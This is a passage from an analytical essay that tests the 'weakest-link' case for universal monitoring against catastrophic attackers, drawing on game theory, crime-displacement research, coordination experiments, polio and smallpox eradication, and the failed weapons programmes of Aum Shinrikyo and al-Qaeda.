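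The outcome depends heavily on the rule for winning a front. Kovenock and colleagues compare Clark and Konrad's rule with one under which the side that spends more on a front always wins it. The attacker then targets at most one front, chosen at random, and with the original values of 200 and 40 he doesn't attack at all one time in five. In Varian's model of one attacker and one defender, the attacker gives up altogether if his ratio of costs to potential gains is higher than the defender's. Premise 2 of the weakest-link argument, that no threat of punishment will deter the attacker, doesn't rule this out, because an attacker who doesn't fear prison may still drop a plan he expects to fail.

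### Why one careless party discourages the rest

Displacement sends attackers elsewhere, which makes other people's precautions less useful. Kunreuther and Heal describe a different problem, in which defenders lose their reason to invest even though attackers don't move.

Two airlines decide whether to screen the bags they check in. An airline can lose a plane to a bomb in one of its own bags or in a bag transferred from the other airline, and it has no time to inspect transferred bags. In the numerical example, an airline that doesn't screen has a 20 percent chance of loading a bomb that explodes on its own plane. A bomb from an unscreened bag also has a 10 percent chance of reaching the other airline. A lost plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. (The probabilities are far higher than real ones, to make the sums easy.)

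If the other airline screens its bags, screening costs 185 and saves an expected loss of 200, so it is worthwhile. If the other airline doesn't screen, screening costs 185 and leaves an expected loss of 100 from transferred bags, for a total of 285. Not screening then has an expected cost of 280, less than the sum of the 200 and 100 losses because a plane can be destroyed only once. Therefore either both airlines screen or neither does, though both would be better off if both screened.

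Kunreuther and Heal's real-world example is the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988. By their account, the suitcase with the bomb started in Malta, and nobody inspected it when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London.

How much incentive is lost depends on how many others are careless and on how the harm spreads. A bomb explodes only once, so each airline is less likely to receive it as the number of airlines grows, but a computer virus can infect every machine on a network. With the same numbers and ten computers, an owner would pay up to 200 for protection if the other nine were safe, 180 if one of them was not, and only about 77 if none were. As the number of unprotected machines grows without limit, the amount approaches zero.

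A contagious germ is more like the computer virus than the bomb. But in this example, a single careless country reduces the others' reason to invest by only a tenth, so they would stop investing only if they were already close to giving up. In that case, governments that believed their monitoring was useless would stop paying for it, and the no-value claim might come true for a different reason than its supporters have in mind.

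Kunreuther and Heal treat the chance of a bomb at each unscreened airline as fixed. If bombers watched which airlines screened bags, they would choose the ones that didn't, so each new screening system would raise the risk at the remaining unscreened airlines. Those airlines would then have more reason to invest in screening, whereas in the fixed-risk model, other airlines' failure to screen gives them less.

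The airlines can also pressure the one that refuses to screen bags. Their trade association could require screening, and members could decline bags transferred from non-members. Kunreuther and Heal note that El Al already inspected transferred bags itself. Similarly, a country next to a haven can refuse to trade in certain equipment or check what comes across the border, though it can't inspect every traveller for a virus that has not yet caused symptoms.

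### Hijackers, embassies and the years after 2001

The best-known evidence that terrorists adapt to security comes from airports. In January 1973, the United States began screening all airline passengers with metal detectors. According to Sandler and Arce, terrorists immediately switched from hijacking planes to kidnapping people.

They rely on work by Sandler and Walter Enders. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (1993), Enders and Sandler used quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They related the number of attacks of each type to earlier numbers of every type, and tested whether the levels shifted when a new policy began. After airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell and other kinds of hostage-taking increased. After the United States fortified its embassies, attacks on them fell but assassinations rose.

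William Landes, in *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961–1976* (1978), estimated that without mandatory screening there would have been 41 to 67 hijackings of American planes between 1973 and 1976 in addition to the 11 that took place. But many hijackers of that period were not terrorists, and some just wanted to get to Cuba. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (2005), separated the two groups and found that tighter security reduced hijackings by people without terrorist aims but had no clear effect on those by terrorists. If they are right, part of the apparent shift to kidnapping may have had another cause, since the people who gave up hijacking were often not the people who took hostages.

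The weakest-link argument depends on attackers moving between countries, but a shift from planes to kidnappings shows only a change of method. Enders and Sandler looked for movement between countries in *Distribution of Transnational Terrorism among Countries by Income Class and Geography after 9/11* (2006), using data from 1968 to 2003. They expected that when rich countries tightened their security after September 2001, attacks would move to poor countries, which could afford less security. They found no such move overall, but they did find one in attacks that killed or injured Americans. They also found a shift towards the Middle East and Asia.

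This is mixed evidence for displacement between countries. Attacks shifted by region but mostly not by wealth, and wealth is a better guide than region to how well a country can guard itself. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq also put many American soldiers and contractors within reach of armed groups in those regions, so some of the shift may reflect new targets nearby rather than attackers avoiding airport security in the United States.

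Sandler and Arce point out that about 40 percent of international terrorist attacks targeted the United States, and that nearly all of these took place abroad in the years before their article, with September 11 as the major exception. They attribute this to security at home that pushed attacks elsewhere. Another possible explanation is that most groups hostile to the United States were based abroad and attacked the Americans they could reach. Incident counts can't distinguish between these explanations. They also can't provide a value for m, because nobody knows how many plots each government's precautions prevented altogether.

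### How far criminals move

Criminologists have studied displacement much more often, and usually find that it is partial. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures such as better locks, lighting and cameras. These evaluations contained 574 checks for displacement to other places, times, targets or methods. Researchers saw some displacement in 26 percent of the checks and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the reach of the measure, in 27 percent. Where crime moved to other places, the increase there was usually smaller than the fall in the protected area.

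A newer review by Braga, Turchan, Papachristos and Hureau, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (2019), covered 65 studies in which police concentrated on a few streets with a lot of crime. Crime on nearby streets was more likely to fall than to rise. One explanation is that offenders don't know exactly where the extra policing ends. Another is that many crimes are spontaneous, and a man who doesn't get into a fight outside one bar won't necessarily look for one elsewhere.

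In a large experiment in Bogotá, Blattman, Green, Ortega and Tobón (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, studied 1,919 high-crime street segments, some of which the city chose at random for more police patrols, better municipal services or both. Property crime seemed to move to nearby streets, while the most serious violent crimes did not. Thieves have a reason to go where it's easier to steal, whereas someone with a grudge against one person has much less reason to look for a different victim. A person who wants to kill as many people as possible is more like the thief, because he can pursue the same aim elsewhere.

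### Choosing where to prepare

These studies all concern people choosing where, when or how to strike. In the weakest-link argument, an attacker chooses where to prepare, and the harm reaches everyone whichever country he chooses, so he has one less reason to stay where he is. A terrorist who wants to kill people in Paris gains little from weak airport security on another continent, but someone who wants to start a worldwide pandemic can begin anywhere he can do the work.

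But preparation takes much longer than a robbery or a hijacking and is harder to move. A weapon-maker in a new country may need a visa, money, a laboratory, people he can trust and suppliers who will deal with him. If he can't speak the language, or his skills depend on colleagues at home, he may never get as far as he would have at home if nobody had been watching him. Each step also gives the authorities another chance to notice him. Officials at home may ask why he sent all his savings abroad, or a supplier may wonder why a newcomer without an employer wants laboratory equipment.

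The formula assumes that moving never hinders an attacker, so it overstates how useful the haven would be. If every attacker in the covered countries moved, but half of them failed or got caught because of the move, the ten-year risk with one attempt every ten years would be 41 percent instead of 63 percent. Coverage would then still have considerable value. Border checks and cooperation between intelligence services could reduce the risk further, although neither applies to what happens inside the haven.

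Burglars, however, are probably a poor guide to the most determined attackers. A burglar who gives up because of new street lighting loses one evening's income, while someone willing to spend a year making a weapon, and to die from it, will put up with much more trouble to find a safe place to work. Attackers with money and organization are also likely to move more easily than the rest, and they have the best chance of success. Because m in the formula is a share of only the attempts that would have succeeded, it could be high even if most would-be attackers never left home.

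An organization that already has members in several countries can also give the dangerous work to those under the weakest monitoring, so that nobody has to cross a border until the weapon is ready. A lone attacker may get some of the same benefit by using the haven's firms or computers remotely. This kind of displacement takes little effort, but he is still subject to monitoring at home if he has to receive a parcel, assemble the weapon or release it there.

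## Laboratory experiments on weakest-link games

Laboratory experiments can test Hirshleifer's hopeful prediction that people will contribute without compulsion when everyone's protection depends on the smallest contribution. They cannot settle whether an engineered virus is a weakest-link threat, because the experimenter chooses how contributions determine protection.

In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil put Texas A&M undergraduates into groups of 14 to 16. In each round, every student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and afterwards learned only the smallest number in the group. Each student then earned, in dollars,

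0.60 + 0.20 × (smallest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number)

Each student earned $1.30 for the round if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. But a student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10.

The students' first choices of effort varied widely. According to Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, 72 percent of the students had dropped to 1 within ten rounds. The lowest choice never rose above 4 in any of the seven groups.

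The students understood the rules. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, 84 percent chose 7 straight away, and by the fifth round 96 percent did. When the cost came back, 84 percent were choosing 1 within five rounds, so the successful rounds had built little lasting trust. This is discouraging for plans in which rich countries pay for everyone's monitoring for a few years and then stop. A temporary bonus for success may work better. *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013) cites an experiment in which groups coordinated better after a temporary rise in the gains from coordinating.

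Pairs of students did much better with the same payoffs. Among students who kept the same partner, 90 percent reached an effort of 7 within seven rounds. Effort showed no clear trend when partners changed every round.

### Why pairs succeed and large groups fail

A year before van Huyck and colleagues published their results, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) reported a more encouraging result in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They compared the weakest-link, summation and best-shot rules. When players moved one after another, the results strongly supported the theory that free riding is mildest under the weakest-link rule and worst under best shot. When players chose simultaneously, they only partly reached the theoretical ideal.

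The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Harrison and Hirshleifer's weakest-link players played in pairs. Taking turns also removes much of the risk. With van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs, a second player who sees that her partner has chosen 7 earns $1.30 by matching him and $1.20 by choosing 6. The first player can foresee this, so he can choose 7 with little fear. If they choose at the same time, he has to guess what she will do. Cartwright and colleagues report that taking turns also helped in three-person games, though some groups still failed.

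In a larger group, each player has to trust more people. Raising one's effort by a step costs 10 cents and returns 20 if everyone else chooses at least that level, so it pays only if the chance of that is above one half. If each of the others independently chooses at least that level with probability p, the chance that all of them do in a group of n is p<sup>n−1</sup>. The table shows how high p has to be for the experiment's payoffs and for a case where success is worth a hundred times its cost.

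| Players | Success worth twice its cost | Success worth 100 times its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1% |
| 4 | 79% | 22% |
| 16 | 95.5% | 74% |
| 195 | 99.6% | 97.7% |

A pandemic that killed billions would do a country far more harm than inspecting its laboratories would, so the last column is probably closer to governments' situation. Even then, each of 195 governments would need to be almost 98 percent sure that every other one would do its part. The calculation overstates the problem if governments follow their allies or can see what others have already done. It also assumes that effort above the minimum is worthless. If some attackers stay in their own country, a government benefits from catching them whatever other governments do, so it needs to trust the others much less.

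More information about the others' choices doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Van Huyck and colleagues sometimes showed a large group everyone's choices instead of only the smallest one, and Crawford concludes that this made little difference. *When and Why*, Devetag and Ortmann's 2006 survey of such experiments, finds that full information seems to help small groups.

The strictness of the rule matters as well as the size of the group. In another experiment by van Huyck and colleagues, students in groups of nine earned more when the group's middle choice was higher and when their own choice was close to it. These groups settled near the middle choice of their first round instead of falling to the lowest choice. Devetag and Ortmann warn that the penalties for a wrong guess also differed between the two games, so the change of rule may not explain the whole difference.

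### When nobody knows how much is enough

The students in Van Huyck and colleagues' experiments knew exactly what each level of effort would bring, but governments don't know how thorough DNA screening has to be to stop a determined attacker. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) tested the effects of such uncertainty under two rules in *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, first circulated in 2021 as *All It Takes Is One*.

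The experiment put students in Vienna into groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens. A player's first ten contributed tokens cost €0.10 each and the next ten €0.50 each, and every contributed token returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group missed a threshold, everyone lost €15. Under the weakest-link rule, every player had to reach the threshold. Under summation, the group's total had to reach a threshold ten times as high. Some groups knew the exact threshold, while others knew only that it lay within a range. Before choosing, players could propose a group total and pledge an amount themselves, but neither was binding. The table gives the average chance of avoiding the loss.

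| Threshold per player | Weakest link | Summation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90% | 60% |
| Between 14 and 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Between 10 and 20 | 15% | 50% |

With a known threshold, the weakest-link groups did better than the summation groups, which fits Hirshleifer's view that the weakest-link rule discourages free riding. Contributing 15 tokens cost a player €3.50, far less than the €15 at stake, and 99 percent of the players gave at least that much. With the widest range of possible thresholds, average contributions hardly changed, but 5 percent of the players contributed nothing. If such players are spread at random, a group of ten has a 40 percent chance of including at least one. The others can make up for a player who gives nothing only under summation. In 40 percent of the weakest-link groups, somebody gave less than the lowest possible threshold, so the group was certain to fail.

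Standard theory suggested that a wide range would ruin cooperation under summation but not necessarily under the weakest-link rule. Earlier experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg confirmed the prediction about summation, with success falling from 80 percent to 7 percent. Carlsson and colleagues suspect that their own players did better because they mostly kept their pledges. The earlier players also had five practice rounds to learn how others behaved. The weakest-link result also needs repeating, because it comes from only 28 groups and small changes in the set-up may have such large effects.

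### Talking, leading by example and growing slowly

Carlsson and colleagues also had their players play each game once without pledges. Under the weakest-link rule with a known threshold, 30 percent of groups succeeded without pledges and 90 percent with them. With the widest range of possible thresholds, pledges raised the chance of success only from 2 percent to 15 percent. This suggests that governments would find it easier to keep a treaty with a definite standard, such as screening every DNA order above a given length, than a promise to do enough.

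Devetag and Ortmann conclude from their survey that failure to coordinate is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Groups do better when they can exchange messages, earn more from success, play more rounds, and raise their effort in smaller steps. They argue that most of these conditions also make an experiment more like real life. But they concede that researchers have rarely chosen payoffs to match any real problem, so it is unclear how much the same conditions would help governments.

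Talk also seems to become less effective as groups grow. Cartwright and colleagues describe an experiment in which one player read out a prepared speech urging everyone to coordinate. The speech worked in pairs but not in groups of ten.

Cartwright and colleagues ran an experiment with van Huyck and colleagues' payoffs in which one player in each group of four chose publicly before the other three. Some leaders chose high numbers and their groups followed, but in most groups earnings stayed low. Volunteers did no better as leaders than players picked at random. A country that adopts strict DNA screening before any other is also leading by example, though it has 194 possible followers instead of three.

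Weber tried another approach in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*. He began with small groups and added members one at a time, making sure newcomers knew how well the group had done so far. He notes that large groups had never coordinated efficiently in earlier experiments of this type. Some of his large groups kept up high effort, although many eventually collapsed.

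A treaty could grow in the same way, from a few willing countries to nearly all. But in Weber's experiment, a small group's earnings depended only on its own members, so two people who trusted each other got the full reward at once. Under a strict weakest-link rule, two countries that monitored perfectly would get nothing until the last country joined, so they would have no success to show newcomers. Growing slowly is therefore a good plan only if partial coverage gives its members some protection.

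### Excluding the lowest contributor

In *Excludability*, Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) tested whether the threat of exclusion makes people contribute more. They put 272 economics students at the University of Valencia into teams of four. The teams played ten rounds and then an unexpected ten more. Each player kept whatever they didn't contribute and received twice the team's output, which was the average, smallest or largest contribution, depending on the version of the game.

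In some teams, the member who contributed least got no share of the output, unless all four contributed the same amount. In others, the excluded player's share went to the remaining members. The table shows the average contribution as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Output depends on | No exclusion | Exclusion | Exclusion, with the share going to the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average contribution | 31% | 88% | 97% |
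| Smallest contribution | 22% | 44% | 77% |
| Largest contribution | 35% | 99% | 94% |

Exclusion alone nearly solved the problem under the average and best-shot rules. Under the weakest-link rule it seemed to double contributions, but with only six teams in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance. The teams could punish the lowest contributor, but his contribution still determined the output that the others shared.

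Countries facing a haven have even less power than these teams, because they can't exclude it from the benefits of a world without pandemics. They could instead withhold trade or loans, for example, and give better terms to countries with strict monitoring. Passing on the excluded player's share had a large effect in the experiment, which is some reason to think that such rewards would help. But that share came out of the team's output, and if the lowest contributor had given nothing, there would have been no output to pass on.

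Some experimenters have let groups exclude low contributors. Croson and colleagues mention a 2012 study by Riedl and others in which players chose whom to play with. The high contributors shut out the low ones, who learned to contribute more. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, players could leave their group or merge it with another, and most communities ended up with large groups that cooperated well.

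These remedies work because a player who has left the group can no longer lower the group's earnings. A coalition of countries can expel a member that refuses to monitor its laboratories, but a contagious germ released from one of those laboratories would still reach all the other countries. Expulsion protects the coalition only if the attacker needs something that the remaining members control, such as a scarce material.

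### From students to governments

Most of these students were strangers at separate screens, whereas governments know one another, negotiate for years and can threaten or pay a reluctant country. In these respects, the experiments probably understate how well governments can coordinate.

In other respects, the experiments may make cooperation look easier than it would be for governments. Van Huyck and colleagues' students could earn between about $6 and $35 in a typical two-hour session, and none had to defend an unpopular surveillance law to voters. All the players in a group also had the same costs and rewards, so they agreed on the best outcome and only had to trust each other to aim for it. A government that objects to monitoring for reasons beyond cost doesn't share that aim, so more trust wouldn't change its mind.

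Players also couldn't cheat in secret, because the computer counted what they actually gave, whatever they had pledged. But a government can report full coverage while its inspectors do nothing, and other countries may learn the truth only after an attack. Van Huyck and colleagues' students learned after every round that somebody had chosen 1. Without such feedback, countries might go on paying for protection they don't have.

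Most of the experiments also have no attacker. In Carlsson and colleagues' game, the computer drew the threshold at random rather than targeting the player who had contributed least. Experiments in which two groups compete are a little closer to having an attacker, because each group faces human opponents. Carlsson and colleagues cite one in which letting members talk within their own group made the outcome less efficient because the groups were competing.

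Kovenock and colleagues tested their model of a defender with several fronts by having people play both attackers and defenders. Attackers tended to concentrate on a single front, even under the rule where the theory predicts they will attack every front at once. But both sides chose at the same time, so attackers couldn't look for a gap before deciding where to strike.

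## Historical cases: polio, Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda

Polio, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda each provide real-world evidence about some of the argument's premises. Three hand-picked cases can't show how often havens lead to attacks. Aum and al-Qaeda are well known because they got unusually far with their plans, and plots that the police broke up early, or that the plotters gave up, may have left no record. Polio is much better documented, but nobody spreads it on purpose.

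### Why the last infected country matters

Disease eradication is the nearest real match to the weakest-link rule, because a disease that survives in one country can return to all the others. A virus dies out in a population once each infected person passes it on to fewer than one other on average. If an infected person would infect R others in a population with no immunity, this happens when the immune share exceeds

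1 − 1/R

With R at 5, the immunization threshold is 80 percent. Suppose that 194 countries of equal size immunize 95 percent of their people and one more country of that size immunizes 60 percent. The virus survives in that last country because people mostly meet their neighbours, so eradication requires every country to immunize more than 80 percent of its people. The world average of nearly 95 percent would be enough if people mixed as freely with foreigners as with neighbours.

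Travellers carry the virus everywhere, and it lasts where enough people can catch it, whereas an attacker might seek out the least protected country. The rule is also less strict than Bostrom's requirement of "virtually perfect reliability", since a fifth of the people in every country can stay unprotected. Missing one child usually makes no difference, unlike missing an attacker, who could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

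The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* quotes Scott Barrett's 2003 argument that the last country to eliminate a disease eradicates it for the whole world, but takes only its own benefit into account. The other countries can then stop vaccinating. If vaccination costs each of them $10 million a year, the last country's success would save the other 194 almost $2 billion a year, but its government may not think eliminating the disease is worth an extra $50 million of its own money.

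Smallpox should have been an easier case. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) finds that, in theory, countries had no reason to free-ride on one another. But some lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease, so eradication depended on foreign help, which was hard to raise even though the worldwide benefits were more than 400 times the costs. *Smallpox and Global Governance* attributes part of this difficulty to free-riding among the rich countries asked to pay.

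*Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) shows that where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high rate that stops short. A country that vaccinates nearly everyone pays almost the full cost every year, forever, when a little more effort would end it. This result is about the best use of money, and it does not show that partial coverage is worthless, because a high rate still prevents most of the disease.

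The reasoning also doesn't apply well to weapons. Once smallpox was eradicated, countries could permanently save the money they had spent on vaccinating against it, which is why eliminating a disease from the last infected country is so valuable. Knowledge of how to build a weapon can't be eradicated, so governments would have to keep monitoring even after every country had joined. Universal coverage would increase safety but wouldn't bring a similar permanent saving.

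### The boycott in northern Nigeria

In 2003, religious and political leaders in several northern Nigerian states claimed that the polio vaccine contained substances that would make girls infertile or infect children with HIV. Kano state stopped vaccinating for most of a year. It resumed in July 2004 with doses from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country whose vaccine local leaders were willing to trust.

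Nigeria's polio cases rose from about 200 in 2002 to nearly 800 in 2004 and more than 1,100 in 2006. In *Resurgence of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 Transmission and Consequences of Importation* (2006), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted 21 formerly polio-free countries that had imported the virus between 2002 and 2005, mainly from Nigeria. Some of those importations happened before the boycott, so the boycott can't explain all 21. In 2005 Yemen had more than 470 cases and Indonesia, which had supplied Kano's vaccine, had about 300. Controlling the outbreaks is usually estimated to have cost around $500 million.

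A few states in one country thus did serious damage as far away as Southeast Asia. But travellers carrying the virus started large outbreaks mainly in countries where many children had missed their vaccinations, and seldom in well-vaccinated ones. Premise 5 of the weakest-link argument, that nothing outside the haven contains the harm, was therefore false for any country that had vaccinated its own children, though it would be true of a new germ for which nobody had a vaccine.

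### Two countries left

Wild polio now circulates continuously only in Afghanistan and Pakistan. By 23 October 2026, Afghanistan had reported 42 cases for the year, twice its total for 2025, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). By 1 December, Pakistan had reported 11, according to IANS's *Pakistan reports 11th polio case in 2026 from Khyber Pakhtunkhwa* (2026). Together they had reported at least 53, compared with 52 in all of 2025. The Afghan number is uncertain because, according to Khaama Press's *Afghanistan Reports Six New Polio Cases, 2026 Total Reaches 42* (2026), the World Health Organization's August update gave a different count and the Afghan health ministry had reportedly questioned some of the cases.

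The reasons for the rise are partly political. VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) points to the Taliban's ban on house-to-house vaccination in September 2024, which meant parents had to bring their children to mosques and other sites. Afghan officials instead blame the return of large numbers of refugees from Pakistan. In Pakistan, gunmen regularly attack vaccination teams and the police who guard them. In the first days of November 2026, attackers killed two police officers and kidnapped five polio workers. Help from abroad, which was enough for a country that wanted to eliminate smallpox but couldn't afford to, does much less where armed groups or the government obstruct vaccination.

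The number of children with wild polio also rose, from 12 in 2023 (as of late December) to 99 in 2024. Eradication requires reaching zero cases, so a campaign can come within a dozen and still fail. According to WHO's *Statement of the Forty-Third Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2025), the current target is to certify the end of wild polio by 2027 and of the most important vaccine-derived strain by 2029. Vaccine-derived strains come from the weakened live virus in the oral vaccine, which can regain its strength as it spreads among unvaccinated children. So even after the wild virus is gone, a country that keeps using the oral vaccine could endanger those that have stopped.

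The necessity claim is therefore true for eradication, since polio in two of 195 countries has kept the whole world vaccinating. But the no-value claim is badly wrong if the aim is to control the disease. The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026) reports that wild polio cases have fallen 99.9 percent since 1988, all under incomplete coverage. Even in Pakistan, cases fell from an estimated 20,000 a year to 31 in 2025, according to Arab News' *Pakistan to launch last nationwide polio vaccination campaign of this year* (2026). Most countries have had almost no polio for decades, including during the Nigerian boycott.

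Other diseases follow the same pattern. *The niche reduction approach* names only two diseases eradicated worldwide, smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest. But it notes that Western countries got rid of malaria and plague, which still circulate elsewhere. Partial coverage can therefore work, since travelers with malaria have not brought the disease back to all of Europe.

### How smallpox ended

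The campaign that ended smallpox did not vaccinate everyone. When the World Health Organization stepped up its efforts in 1967, it planned to vaccinate at least 80 percent of the population in every affected country. The virus persisted in some crowded places that had passed that mark. In eastern Nigeria, the American doctor William Foege had too little vaccine for a mass campaign, so his teams looked for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each one. Transmission stopped there within months, although only a minority of the population had been vaccinated.

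Other countries took up this method, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Teams had to search for cases in every country, but they had to protect only the people who might catch the disease from a known patient. Universal coverage therefore meant finding every outbreak, which was far cheaper than vaccinating everyone.

The method suited smallpox because patients develop an unmistakable rash and the vaccine still works if people get it within a few days of exposure. Polio paralyses only about one in 200 of those it infects, and the rest can spread it without anyone noticing, so finding the visible cases isn't enough. A secret weapons laboratory is probably more like polio. If it looks like any other small laboratory, inspectors can't wait for a visible sign and then search the neighbourhood. But if preparations leave a sign, such as an unusual purchase, a worldwide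 search for that sign could replace surveillance of everybody.

Smallpox came back once, in 1978, when a medical photographer caught it at the University of Birmingham in England, where a laboratory kept the virus for research. She died, and her mother also caught it but survived. Health officials quarantined and vaccinated their contacts, and nobody else fell ill. The virus had escaped in a country whose public health services were good enough to contain it.

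### Aum Shinrikyo in a well-policed country

Aum Shinrikyo began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would help avert, but later decided that they should bring it about. The group spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and about a dozen people in its inner circle carried out the attacks. Aum is one of the closest examples of what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual.

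Much of what outsiders know about the cult's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), which draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders, some of them on death row. In 1990, members drove trucks through the Tokyo area and sprayed a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin. Their targets included the parliament, an airport and two American naval bases. In 1993 they tried anthrax, first from the roof of one of their own buildings. Neither effort seems to have harmed anyone. Some members were accidentally exposed to what they had made and also stayed healthy.

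The cult most likely failed because it never had a harmful strain of either bacterium, but Bleek thinks it would probably have failed anyway. Even with the right strain, its members would have had trouble growing it, and if they had succeeded, they would almost certainly have poisoned or infected themselves. Their equipment for spreading it was also crude. The head of the programme had studied virology and had little practical experience with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that Danzig, presenting the study, said growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe.

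The cult's chemists did succeed in making the nerve agent sarin, which the cult released in the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (1999). Danzig and colleagues consider the chemical programme more capable than this attack suggests. But sarin, anthrax and botulinum toxin don't spread from person to person. Although the cult wanted to end the world, the weapons it worked on could at most have devastated a city, so its history doesn't test premise 1, that one success harms everyone.

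Aum did all this in Japan, a rich country with a capable police force and little crime. A map of havens that marked only failed states would have shown Japan as safe, but Aum's compounds were a gap in the country's coverage. After the anthrax release, neighbours complained of a foul smell and a jelly-like substance that rained down on them. Police took samples, but laboratories did not test them until after the subway attack, almost two years later.

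Even this patchy policing hindered the cult. In the autumn of 1990, the police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It didn't resume the biological work in earnest until 1992. The cult also avoided ordering bacteria from legitimate collections, presumably because it feared investigators would trace the purchase. It had to rely on soil samples, an attempted theft and a sympathizer, which is probably why it ended up with harmless strains.

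These episodes are relevant to premise 2, that no threat of punishment will deter the attacker. Asahara's inner circle was willing to kill huge numbers of people, yet it changed its plans twice to avoid discovery. Record-keeping by suppliers can therefore hinder determined attackers even if it never leads to an arrest.

The cult did have a remote refuge. In 1993 it bought Banjawarn Station, a sheep property about 800 kilometres northeast of Perth, and tested sarin there, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. Bleek says that Aum bought land in Australia to look for uranium. The sarin claim may be less secure than it sounds, because the second edition of the study by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, published in Japanese as *オウム真理教* (2012), has an appendix titled "Sarin test in Australia?" In any case, it was in Japan that the cult made the sarin for its attacks.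 The members' trip to Australia also drew attention to them when customs officers in Perth found mislabelled chemicals in their luggage and a court fined two of them.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* concludes that a deadly biological attack may be much harder than people often suggest, since a group with so much money, dedication and staff failed. Bleek partly agrees but warns against generalizing from such a strange case. The cult was careless and easily distracted, and it spent time on plans for earthquake machines and giant mirrors in space. A more disciplined group might have got further with the same resources.

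### Al-Qaeda's laboratory in Kandahar

Al-Qaeda had the haven that Aum lacked. From 1996 to 2001 the Taliban protected its leaders in Afghanistan and had no interest in stopping their preparations. Osama bin Laden said in 1998 that acquiring weapons of mass destruction was a religious duty. Mowatt-Larssen had led the US government's efforts to find out what weapons the group had. His *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010) describes an anthrax project that bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ran personally.

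In early 1999 Zawahiri recruited a Pakistani government biologist, Rauf Ahmed, who bought equipment and set up a laboratory in Kandahar. Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a biochemistry degree, worked on the anthrax. Neither man knew about the other. In August 2001 Sufaat reportedly told Zawahiri that he had produced a lethal strain, but investigators never found a usable weapon. The American invasion began in October. By the end of the year, Malaysian police had arrested Sufaat at the border and Pakistani police had arrested Ahmed at his home in Islamabad.

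The project had lasted less than three years. Al-Qaeda had a haven for all of that time, but it couldn't find the skills there and had to bring in specialists from Pakistan and Malaysia. After the invasion, they were within reach of the police in those countries. Premise 3, that an attacker can complete every step inside one territory, was only partly true of anthrax in Afghanistan.

Freedom to operate in Afghanistan was not enough for al-Qaeda to build a nuclear bomb. The group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan as early as 1993 or 1994. In the summer of 2001, bin Laden met Bashiruddin Mahmood, who had run a plutonium reactor in Pakistan. According to George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, Mahmood told bin Laden that a weapons programme would be too hard for al-Qaeda because producing the nuclear material was so expensive. Bin Laden asked what would follow if he already had some, but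 there is no sign that he did. His years in Afghanistan brought him no closer to obtaining it, because that depended on the guards and accountants at nuclear sites in other countries.

In June 2003, the US government warned of a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) recalls that senior American politicians and scholars also predicted a mass-casualty attack within five or ten years of Aum's attack. Mowatt-Larssen considers several possible reasons why no such attack came. The campaign after September 2001 may have broken up the weapons programmes. The weapons may have been too difficult to acquire. Or al-Qaeda's leaders may have refused to settle for anything small, since Zawahiri called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway in favour of "something better".

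How much the haven mattered depends on which of these reasons is right. If the invasion stopped a project that was close to success, a few more undisturbed years might have been disastrous. If Sufaat was stuck, or had exaggerated his results, more time might have produced only more failures. The evidence doesn't settle this. Mowatt-Larssen favours the first explanation enough to conclude that governments must keep denying terrorists a safe haven.

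### How much havens matter to terrorists

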